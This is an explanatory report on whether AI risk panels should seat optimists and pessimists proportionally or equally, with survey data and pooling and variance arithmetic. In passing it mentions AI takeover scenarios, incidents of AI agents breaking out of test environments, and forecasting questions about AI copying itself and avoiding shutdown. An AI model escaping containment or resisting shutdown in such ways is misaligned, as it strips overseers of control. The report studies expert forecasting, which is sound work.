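# Proportional or Equal Seats for Optimists and Pessimists on AI Risk Panels

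## What AI risk panels are for, and why their membership matters

An AI risk panel is a group of people who judge how likely artificial intelligence is to cause serious harm, on behalf of a researcher, a company or a public body. On some panels the members meet and argue, while on others they only answer the same questionnaire. Panel members can disagree far more than expert advisers usually do. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports one group whose median member put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and another whose median member put it at 0.12%. When views differ this much, the choice of members largely determines the panel's answer.

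### What an expert elicitation involves

Researchers call the procedure expert elicitation. Morgan defines it in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* as seeking "carefully reasoned judgments from experts about an uncertain quantity", often in the form of subjective probabilities. A subjective probability expresses how strongly a person believes something, given all their evidence. More loosely, elicitation covers any structured procedure for getting probabilities or other judgments from experts.

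*The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* recommends expert elicitation where governments must set policy before conclusive evidence arrives. AI catastrophe fits that description because there are no past cases to count. But Morgan cautions that the method requires somebody with predictive expertise on the topic, and that such expertise is more doubtful the more the outcome depends on how people and societies behave. AI risk depends a good deal on that behavior. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) also worried that few experts know both AI development and the fields in which AI might do damage.

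*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 international experts on 24 kinds of AI risk, conducted in late 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds (here three), read one another's ratings and reasons, and may revise their own. For each risk, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for 2025 to 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. If organisations and governments carried on as they were, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level. They gave AI systems with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%).

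Saeri and colleagues warn that such figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. The interval indicates how far the mean might move with another sample of similar experts, but not how a panel recruited from different circles would answer.

Other procedures have the experts talk to each other. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) follows a protocol named IDEA, for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Each expert first studies the material alone and writes down an estimate with reasons. The group then discusses its disagreements, without having to reach consensus, and each expert gives a second estimate, which may be the same as the first. The last step, aggregation, also called pooling, combines the experts' probabilities into one.

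Organisers ask for numbers because people can mean very different things by the same word. Morgan describes an exercise in which members of a senior science advisory committee at the US Environmental Protection Agency assigned probabilities to everyday words for uncertainty. The lowest probability they would call "likely" varied across four orders of magnitude.

A probability estimate doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates this with a die. You have seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six, and it could be as high as four in six if the three hidden sides all have stars. Going by the sides you have seen, you might estimate it at one in three. Likewise, a panel member who answers "25%" to a question about catastrophe may have firm evidence for and against it or almost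 no evidence, which is one reason to collect members' reasoning along with their numbers.

### Optimists, pessimists and camps

In this report, a pessimist is someone who assigns a high probability to an AI-caused catastrophe, and an optimist is someone who assigns a low one, regardless of how much they expect AI to benefit people. Some studies call these groups "concerned" and "skeptical" instead. No fixed percentage divides the two, and the labels mean little without a specified outcome and date.

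Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, is a prominent pessimist. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he said in a Toronto lecture that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems with goals of their own would "call the shots" on Earth, and that people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. He put the three-year risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told a podcast, speaking as a private citizen, that the risk for the next year alone was nearer 10% than 1%. He used to sound more optimistic. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Semafor, 2026) describes him as a longstanding believer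 that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. Because views can change like this, a panel that sorted its members into camps a few years ago may need to sort them again.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and now runs the company AMI Labs, is the best-known optimist. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He said recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments were "totally preventable" and came from badly designed containment. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), a report in Korean, covers his remarks in Seoul in October, when he called an AI takeover science fiction. He argued that present systems are not clever enough to control humanity, and that AI advances gradually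 across many fields, so no all-powerful system can suddenly appear.

Credentials will not settle whether to invite Christiano or LeCun, since Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, are both deeply concerned about AI risk. The two men's statements are also hard to compare. Christiano's definition of takeover includes futures in which people survive but are not in charge, while LeCun has spoken of both extinction and takeover without giving a probability for either in these remarks. An elicitation would have to get both men to answer the same precisely worded question.

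A camp is a group of experts who give similar estimates for similar reasons. Two experts may both put the risk at 1%, one because she expects AI to remain a tool and the other because he expects governments to step in before things go wrong. Giving the first a seat would not represent the second's argument. There is some evidence that experts with similar estimates tend to have similar reasons. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. People who thought the risks overstated also tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own and that humans could always switch off an AI that misbehaved. Only about one in ten of the people Field approached replied, and about ten of the respondents were safety researchers,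 so the survey is better evidence that the clusters exist than of how many experts belong to each.

In this report, "optimist" and "pessimist" refer to how likely someone thinks an AI disaster is, not to how much benefit they expect. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task. Of the respondents, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these "net optimists" gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Among the net pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes. A researcher who expects AI to cure most diseases but also sees a one-in-ten chance of disaster would be a net optimist in that survey, and would count as a pessimist on a panel whose other members put the chance at one in a thousand.

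### Four purposes

People set up panels for at least four reasons, and the reasons pull the membership in different directions.

The simplest purpose of a panel is to report what a field thinks. Grace and colleagues did this by surveying people who had published in leading AI venues. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) draws on a standing panel that answers new questions every month. In the panel's spring 2026 round, 57.5% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years. The members of such a panel should resemble the field, because giving one camp too many seats would make its view look more common than it is.

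A panel may instead have to estimate probabilities, as panels using the IDEA protocol do for each step of a risk model. The best members for this task are the people most likely to judge accurately, and they don't have to be representative of any group. They may even come from outside the field, like superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts.

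Some organisers mainly want to find out why people disagree. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters, partly to identify where experts disagreed most about AI that speeds up AI research. A study like this needs people who can explain each side well, and a view held by one expert in fifty may deserve as many panellists as the majority view.

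Finally, a panel may advise a government. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that policy debates often assume the risks are big enough to matter without anyone stating the number they start from. Published estimates give legislators specific numbers to dispute. Officials who must prepare for several futures need a panel that covers every responsible reading of the evidence, including those that few people hold. Morgan selects experts this way, and writes that the aim is to understand the range of responsible judgments and that a statistically representative sample is usually irrelevant.

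The organisers assembled the groups behind the 20% and 0.12% figures because the groups disagreed. The figures are therefore useful for studying that disagreement, but not for estimating how many experts are on each side. A newspaper would be wrong to average them and report the result as "what experts think".

### What the choice of members does to the answer

Different groups give very different answers to nearly the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University (2026)* compares an event audience with the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed. Before the event, the audience's mean probability of AI-caused extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 50.5%, while the researchers' mean was 16.2% and their median 5%. Some of the gap may come from differences in wording and answer format, and from two years of AI progress between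 the surveys. But the audience had also chosen to attend an event on the subject, and such self-selection can affect any panel that relies on volunteers. Outside AI, *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, reports that the combination and type of experts almost certainly affected its outcome.

Simple arithmetic shows how much is at stake. Take a panel of ten on which every pessimist says 20% and every optimist says 0.12%. With five of each, the average is 10.06%. With one pessimist and nine optimists it is 2.1%. The evidence is the same in both cases and nobody has changed their mind, yet a minister would hear "one in ten" from the first panel and "one in fifty" from the second. (Both figures are plain averages; other pooling rules give other results.)

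There are four main positions on what an organiser should do about this. The first is to use a proportional panel, which allots seats by each camp's share of some defined body of experts. The second is to use a balanced panel, which gives rival camps equal numbers of seats whatever their following. The third, drawn from engineers who assess earthquake hazards, is to represent every technically defensible interpretation, meaning every reading of the evidence that survives expert challenge, however few people hold it. The fourth is to report each camp's figure and reasons separately and publish no combined number.

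Much of the dispute between these positions conflates the number of seats each camp gets with the camp weight, which is the influence a camp has on the pooled figure. A plain average across members links the two, since a camp with half the seats gets half the weight. An organiser can separate them by averaging within each camp first and then choosing each camp's weight. Five pessimists and five optimists, with a weight of one tenth on the pessimists, produce a pooled figure of 2.1%, the same as the proportional panel. One pessimist and nine optimists, with a weight of one half on the pessimist, produce 10.06%.

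Someone can therefore support seating five pessimists and still find an answer of 10% absurd. The number of seats still affects who speaks, what an audience sees and how much a camp's figure depends on one person. Suppose the pessimists have half the weight and one of them says 50% instead of 20%. If that person is the only pessimist, the pooled figure rises from 10% to 25%. If there are five pessimists, it rises to 13%. More seats give a steadier estimate of what a camp believes, but deciding how much weight that belief should get requires a separate argument, whether from the camp's following, its forecasting record or the quality of its reasons.

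## The case for mirroring the field, and the difficulty of saying what the field is

The most obvious reason to give a camp weight is that many experts belong to it, and a proportional panel assigns seats on that basis. Such a panel resembles an opinion poll of the field, but with fewer people, who each have more time to think.

### The attractions of copying a population

Outsiders can check a proportional panel against the population it copies. The organisers of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, listed the experts they wanted to represent. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 28% of the people who joined had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI catastrophe is common, compared with 14% of those invited. Without the list, nobody could have known that this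 group's share had doubled.

A proportional rule also stops an organiser who wants an alarming or soothing report from simply deciding that a favoured camp deserves half the seats, and it stops a small group from winning half the panel by arguing so loudly that everyone comes to think of it as one of the two sides.

A representative sample can also correct a false impression of the field. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its surveys of AI researchers, Katja Grace, who leads the project, recalls people often saying that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. The surveys showed that this was wrong, and would have done so even if every forecast in them were poor. A panel split equally between optimists and pessimists could not have shown this, because it would look the same whether worried researchers made up half the field or a fiftieth.

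### How much evidence a headcount carries

A more ambitious argument holds that the size of a camp is evidence that the camp is right. The classic version is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people, n, vote independently on a yes-or-no question, and each is right with probability p. The chance that exactly k of them are right is C(n,k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. Adding this up for every k above n/2 gives the chance that the majority is right. If p is 0.6, a majority of 11 people is right 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 people is right 98% of the time. If p is 0.4, those chances fall to 25% and 2%, so the majority of a large crowd is almost certain to be wrong when each person is slightly worse than a coin toss.

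AI risk panels usually collect probabilities instead of votes, but similar reasoning applies to averages. Suppose each expert's estimate equals the best possible estimate on today's evidence plus a personal error. If these errors are independent, with mean zero and variance σ², the error in the average of n estimates has variance σ²/n. The average of 100 such estimates would typically miss the best possible estimate by a tenth as much as a single expert's would.

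Experts who read the same papers and repeat the same arguments do not make independent errors. Let r be the correlation between any two experts' errors. The variance of the average then rises to σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Setting this equal to the variance for a smaller group of fully independent experts gives that group's size:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 100 experts and a correlation of 0.2, the result is 100/20.8, so the group is equivalent to about 4.8 independent experts. Adding more hardly helps, since the result can never exceed 1/r, or 5 here. At this correlation, all 2,778 researchers in the survey by Grace and colleagues would be equivalent to just under five independent experts.

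Correlated errors can make the smaller camp worth more independent experts than the larger one. Suppose 90 optimists all rely on one argument, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.5, while 10 pessimists reached their view by separate routes and have a correlation of 0.1. The formula makes the 90 worth 2.0 independent experts and the 10 worth 5.3. (The labels could be swapped.) These correlations are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for catastrophe. They cannot be estimated from the spread of answers to a single question, because experts agree as closely when they share a mistake as when they share an insight.

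Defenders of headcounts can reply that sharing an argument is different from copying a conclusion. If fifty people have each examined an argument and would have dropped it had they found a flaw, their agreement counts for more than one person's. The strength of this reply depends on whether the experts did examine the arguments. AI Impacts asked its 2023 respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and only 10.3% called it a particular interest. Those who had thought about it little or very little gave the same median risk as everyone else, 5%. This is good evidence for AI Impacts' claim that worried enthusiasts did not produce the result. But the headcount still includes people who had discussed the subject a few times at most. Field found, in a much smaller and less systematic sample, that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also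 the least concerned, so the number of optimists may partly reflect unfamiliarity with the subject.

Forecasts whose outcomes are now known give some idea of how far experts share errors. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a LEAP round from late 2025 in which the median expert expected the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the round closed. In an earlier study by the same institute, both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks. When two groups with such different training err in the same direction, adding more members of either will not correct the error.

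Crowd forecasts are sometimes accurate. The research group Epoch AI compared forecasts for 2025 with the results and found that the median was close on most benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best result was 40.7%. The largest miss was on a test of hacking skill, where the median was again too low, by 20 percentage points.

These questions all concern AI progress, and an expert who forecasts benchmarks well might still forecast catastrophes badly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports on 169 superforecasters and subject experts who made forecasts in 2022 about threats to humanity, including AI. The two groups had disagreed sharply about the long-run danger from AI, but they were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had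 resolved by mid-2025, so their records give no reason to count only one group's views. A headcount is some evidence about which camp is right, but much weaker evidence than it appears from the raw numbers. The climate researcher David Keith objected to using headcounts at all, arguing that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is true.

### How the large studies choose their experts

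Two projects come closest to a proportional sample of AI experts, and they define the field differently. AI Impacts defines it by publication record. In 2023 it wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in one of six leading AI venues, about 20,000 people, and 15% took part. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk, so that worried researchers would have no special reason to accept. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the project's newest survey, from 2024, which used much the same method. The page's subtitle summarizes their view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

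A publication rule leaves the organiser little room to pick favourites, but it excludes everyone who studies AI's effects without publishing machine-learning papers. Murphy and colleagues wanted those people too, so for LEAP they tried to recruit the prominent experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. They approached highly cited computer scientists, researchers with top-rated conference papers, leading economists, people who had worked on frontier models or at well-funded AI companies, and research staff at influential policy institutions. They added people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI and let invitees recommend others. Fewer than one in ten of the people they identified took part. The 339 experts who did were 76 computer scientists, 76 industry employees, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists.

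The team weighted the four professions equally in its published results, although people from industry made up 36% of those invited. Equal weighting is reasonable, but it reflects a judgment that economists as a group should count for as much as the people who build the systems.

That decision mattered little in LEAP's first three rounds, where Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the four professions, few of them statistically significant. Economists and AI company staff expected similar things as groups, although popular accounts often cast economists as doubters and AI company staff as enthusiasts. But these rounds covered how fast AI would advance and spread, so economists and computer scientists might still give different odds of disaster.

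Individual experts disagreed a great deal. On many questions, each LEAP panellist gave a range as well as a central forecast. Across these questions, 49% of the total variance was the average variance within each expert's own range, and 51% was variance between different experts' forecasts, so the choice of experts mattered about as much as how unsure each of them was. Because the professions hardly differed, most of the disagreement was between people in the same profession. An organiser who seats three computer scientists, three economists, three industry employees and three policy specialists has therefore done almost nothing to determine the panel's mix of opinions.

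The United Nations set no rule about members' views on risk when it created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through General Assembly resolution 79/325 in August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. The criteria are expertise, a mix of disciplines, and balance of geography and gender, with no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. Leaving out views on risk is understandable, since governments can verify a candidate's nationality far more easily than her estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

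Balancing a panel on other traits can still shift its mix of opinion. Women made up about a tenth of the researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 population, and those who answered generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Respondents who had studied as undergraduates in Asia gave higher median estimates of the chance of extinction or disempowerment than others. A panel with many more women and a wider spread of countries than a machine-learning conference may therefore lean differently from the conference's authors, even if nobody intended it.

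### Which field?

An organiser who wants to match the field's opinions must first decide whose opinions those are. The median machine-learning author in 2023 put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 5%. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster gave about a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100, and the median AI expert gave 12%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists published estimates from prominent people, including five who have devoted much of their careers to AI risk (Roman Yampolskiy, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Dan Hendrycks, Holden Karnofsky and Paul Christiano) and whose estimates range from 46% to 99.9%. With a cut-off of 10%, those five and the tournament's median AI expert would be pessimists, while the median machine-learning author and the median superforecaster would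 be optimists.

Which group is more pessimistic also depends on the question, and people who are relatively optimistic about catastrophe can be relatively pessimistic about much smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a LEAP round from May and June 2026 that asked about a disaster that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster put its probability at 70% and the median expert at 62%.

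Each of these populations could reasonably be considered the field. Machine-learning authors know how the systems work, but publishing papers on training methods doesn't teach them how governments behave in a crisis. Economists study how technologies spread. Superforecasters have the best general record of estimating probabilities, and safety researchers have spent the most time on the arguments about catastrophe.

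But people do not join these professions at random. Many safety researchers chose their work because they were already worried, and few people who find the worry silly will spend a career on it. A researcher who thinks AI companies are endangering the world may refuse to work for one. The share of pessimists in a profession therefore depends partly on who was willing to join it, and only partly on what open-minded people concluded from the evidence. Counting safety researchers as the field more or less ensures a pessimistic panel, but leaving them out excludes the people most familiar with the subject. Early US guidance on seismic hazard called for a judgement of what an informed technical community would think, rather than a literal census of its members.

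### Where a pessimist begins

Even within one population, the size of the pessimist camp depends on where the organiser draws the line. In the 2023 survey of machine-learning authors, a cut-off of 5% makes at least half of the respondents pessimists, because the median answer was 5% or 10% on every version of the question. With a cut-off of 10%, Grace and colleagues found between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording. With a cut-off of 50%, fewer than a third can have been pessimists on one version of the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives the mean answer to that version as 16.2%, and the mean would have been at least 16.7% if a third of respondents had said 50% or more.

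On a proportional panel of twelve, these cut-offs would give pessimists at least six seats, five or six seats, and at most four seats, respectively. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a rule of "at least 5%" could produce a quite different panel from "more than 5%".

Whether someone counts as an optimist or a pessimist can also depend on how the question defines catastrophe and what it assumes. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, where $100 billion of losses counts as catastrophic, the number of risks rated above 10% fell from 18 to five when the question assumed that governments and companies would take pragmatic precautions.

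In the LEAP round of mid-2026, experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, given different speeds of AI progress. The median estimate was 2% if progress up to 2030 was slow and 10% if it was rapid. With a cut-off of 5%, an expert who gave both answers would count as an optimist under slow progress and a pessimist under rapid progress. Two panel members could agree on the risk in each scenario and still be classed differently, because one expects rapid progress and the other does not.

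Some researchers object that the usual survey question is too vague to sort people into optimists and pessimists. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the AI Impacts survey and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. If two respondents both answered 10%, but one was picturing an engineered plague and the other a war between robot armies, their answers do not put them in the same camp.

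An organiser could also divide the field by what experts want done. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, so by that definition the worried camp is the majority. But someone can want a slowdown because of a 2% risk, or oppose one despite a 20% risk because she expects less careful developers to take the lead.

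The cut-off would matter less if opinions formed two separate clusters, but probability estimates mostly don't. Of the eleven people listed in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, five gave figures between 10% and 30%, two were at or near 50%, and three were above 80%. The list has gaps between 50% and 80%, and between Yann LeCun's figure of less than 0.01% and Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin's 10%. But gaps are to be expected among eleven people, and the median machine-learning author's estimate, 5%, falls in the second one. Lists like this favour people known for their views on risk, so they overstate how many experts hold extreme positions. AI Impacts found few confident optimists or pessimists among its 2023 respondents.

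Field found a split between the controllable-tool and uncontrollable-agent views, which suggests that reasons may be more clustered than numbers. The division seems less tidy in the written explanations from the mid-2026 LEAP round. Optimists and pessimists both accepted that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves society less time to adapt. But only some forecasters expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into action before anything killed a tenth of humanity. That disagreement is about politics, and a person could take either side while believing that AI is an uncontrollable agent.

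It is hard to assign panel seats in proportion to experts' views. Surveys show reasonably well how experts' probability estimates are distributed, but any cutoff between optimists and pessimists is arbitrary. Experts' reasons may divide them into real groups, but the evidence on reasons comes from small samples and written comments, which do not show how many experts belong to each group.

### How quickly a seating plan dates

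Opinion also changes while a panel is sitting. In spring 2026 the LEAP organisers repeated a question from summer 2025 about how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society. Among the experts who answered both times, the share who thought AI most likely to be a "technology of the century", like electricity, rose from 38% to 53%. The most common choice among superforecasters changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

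The Forecasting Research Institute also reports how far individuals moved, which matters more for seating. The experts' average rose by only 0.2 of a level, but in those nine months 15% of participants raised their forecasts by more than a level and 11% lowered theirs by more than a level. So even when a field's average barely changes, about a quarter of the people in it may have changed their minds substantially, and a panel member seated as an optimist may no longer be one.

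This scale measures importance rather than danger, so the figures don't show how many experts became pessimists. But the median LEAP expert thinks catastrophe by 2100 is five times as likely if progress is rapid, so anyone who has come to expect a larger impact has some reason to reconsider the risk. Unlike a monthly survey, a committee whose members serve for three years can't follow such changes unless its organisers replace people for changing their minds, which would punish them for doing what an expert ought to do.

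### Twelve seats

Suppose that everyone agrees on the field, the cut-off and the date, and that 10% of the field are pessimists. If an organiser draws twelve panel members at random from this large field, the chance that none of them is a pessimist is 0.9^12, or 28%. The chance of exactly one is 12 × 0.1 × 0.9^11, or 38%, which leaves a 34% chance of two or more.

A random draw of this size can change the panel's answer by a large factor. The table below again assumes that every pessimist says 20% and every optimist 0.12%.

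| Pessimists among the twelve | Chance of drawing such a panel | Average of the twelve answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 0.12% |
| One | 38% | 1.8% |
| Two | 23% | 3.4% |
| Three | 9% | 5.1% |

Panels with four or more pessimists make up the remaining 3%, after rounding. The average for the whole field would be 2.1%. The organiser has followed a fair procedure in every case, but a minister might be told the risk is one in 800 or one in 20.

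Larger panels reduce the problem. A randomly chosen panel needs 29 members to have a 95% chance of including at least one pessimist, and 46 to have the same chance of including at least two. The UN's panel has 40 members, who are not a random sample, but a random sample of that size would include two or more pessimists 92% of the time. The problem nearly disappears in a survey of several hundred people, but a group that large cannot hold a discussion in which everyone has to answer everyone else.

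The usual reply is to fix the numbers in advance, much as pollsters set quotas for age or region. An organiser could reserve the pessimists their share of the seats and draw names at random within each camp, which guarantees that no panel of twelve leaves them out by chance. But the organiser would have to sort candidates by opinion before choosing them, and so would again have to decide on definitions and cut-offs. This restores much of the discretion that the proportional rule was supposed to remove. Candidates who know the rule might also shade their answers to qualify for the camp with more vacancies.

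A proportional quota gives a small camp few seats or none. If pessimists make up 10% of the field, their share of a twelve-seat panel is 1.2 seats, which rounds to one, and a camp with less than about 4% of the field gets none. The single pessimist would have to speak for people who put the risk at 15% and people who put it at 95%, and for those who fear runaway AI agents as well as those who fear human misuse. If she is a poor debater, or holds an unusual version of the view, the other eleven members have no second pessimist to ask. Adding one would raise the camp's share of the seats to 17%, and the panel would no longer mirror the field.

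## The case for seating the camps in equal numbers

A balanced panel avoids the problem of the lone pessimist by giving each camp the same number of seats. The best reason to convene one is to learn why experts disagree, and that takes several people on each side.

### Why a camp needs several members

One person can state a camp's case, but to test it an organiser also needs people who accept the conclusion and dispute the steps. In 2023 Rosenberg and colleagues asked 11 pessimists and 11 optimists whether catastrophe would become more or less likely if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Six pessimists said less likely and five said more likely. Some participants thought such growth would show that people had learned to control very capable AI, while others thought it would mean dangerous AI was close. With only one pessimist, the organisers would have recorded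 one of these answers as the whole camp's view.

Equal numbers also give the most precise comparison between camps. Suppose a panel has a pessimists and b optimists, and individual estimates vary equally within each camp, with variance s². The difference between the two camps' averages then has variance

s²(1/a + 1/b)

Suppose a panel has a pessimists and b optimists, whose estimates are independent and have variance s² within each camp. The difference between the camps' average estimates then has variance s²(a + b)/(ab). For a panel of fixed size, this is smallest when a equals b. With 11 people in each camp, the variance is 0.18s². With two pessimists and 20 optimists, it is 0.55s², about three times as large. A panel with one pessimist in ten would need about 61 members to compare the camps as precisely as 22 people divided equally.

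Multiplying the number of pessimists by the number of optimists gives the number of ways to pair one with the other. A panel of 22 split equally allows 121 pairs, while a panel of two pessimists and 20 optimists allows only 40. For every optimist on the second panel to talk to a pessimist once a fortnight, each pessimist would have to hold ten conversations in that time.

The argument from variance depends on estimates being equally spread within the two camps, and on AI risk they are not. When spreads differ, the split that gives the most precise estimate assigns each camp seats in proportion to its standard deviation. The final estimates that Rosenberg and colleagues list have a standard deviation of 14.7 percentage points among the pessimists and 0.64 among the optimists, so the pessimists would get 21 of the 22 seats. On a logarithmic scale, where a move from 0.1% to 0.2% counts as much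 as one from 10% to 20%, the optimists vary more and would get 18 seats. An organiser who doesn't know the spreads, or can't say which scale matters, has good reason to seat equal numbers.

### Eight weeks of argument

The fullest trial of a balanced panel on AI risk is the study that produced the 20% and 0.12% figures. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 and reported it in 2024, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published an article on it in December 2025. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the institute's 2022 tournament, neither side had substantially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Critics replied that the participants had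 not engaged with each other enough, or that none of them could make the case for AI risk well. The organisers designed the new study partly to test those explanations.

The organisers chose the optimists from people who had given less than a 1% chance of AI-caused extinction in the tournament, had explained their reasoning well and seemed collaborative. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the pessimists, they wanted people likely to put the risk above 10%. They began with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the study, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Several of these pessimists also had good public records as short-range forecasters.

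The median optimist spent 80 hours on the project and the median pessimist spent 31. The optimists first read a series of essays arguing that AI could make this the most important century in history. Participants then debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other camp, in which both had to summarise the other's view. Moderators from the institute ran about 35 of these calls. Most of the optimists also attended three question sessions with specialists in AI risk.

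The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse in which world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population stayed below one million, for at least a million years.

| Estimate of the risk | Pessimists, start | Pessimists, end | Optimists, start | Optimists, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
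| Median | 25% | 20% | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Mean | 28.4% | 23.8% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Lowest | 4% | 2.4% | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% |
| Highest | 65% | 55% | 3% | 2% |

The pessimists' median estimate started at 250 times the optimists' and finished at 167 times. Even then, the least worried pessimist still gave a higher estimate than the most worried optimist.

Discussion explains only some of this movement. Six pessimists lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. OpenAI had released GPT-4 just before the study began, and these three might have changed their minds without meeting an optimist. Another pessimist credited the forum discussions and forecasting exercises with making it seem more likely that AI would take over without killing everyone. Five optimists raised their estimates,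 four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

### Scoring what would change a mind

Most of the work went into finding cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. Everyone then spent about ten minutes forecasting each of the 33 most promising questions and about an hour on each of four.

Rosenberg and colleagues scored each crux by its value of information, which is how much a person should expect to learn from the answer. Write p for someone's present estimate of the risk and q for the estimate after hearing the answer. The size of the change is

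q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

with logarithms to base 10. The value of information is the average of this quantity over the answers "yes" and "no", weighted by how likely the person thinks each is. In one of their illustrations, Alice puts the risk at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and her estimate would rise to 28% if it did and fall to 15.7% if it did not. The changes come to 0.0080 and 0.0027, so the value of information is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.217 to her, so the crux is worth about 2% of the maximum.

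That is typical of the better questions, though it sounds low. Six others, including whether US economic growth would average 4% up to 2030, were worth nothing to the median member of either camp.

Two people may learn a lot from the answer to a question and still disagree as much as before. The study's other score, the value of discrimination, measures how much an answer should be expected to reduce the disagreement between an optimist and a pessimist. The highest-scoring question was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside a test environment. It was the most useful question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs. The pair with the median score were an optimist and a pessimist called Blake and Yael in the report.

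| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

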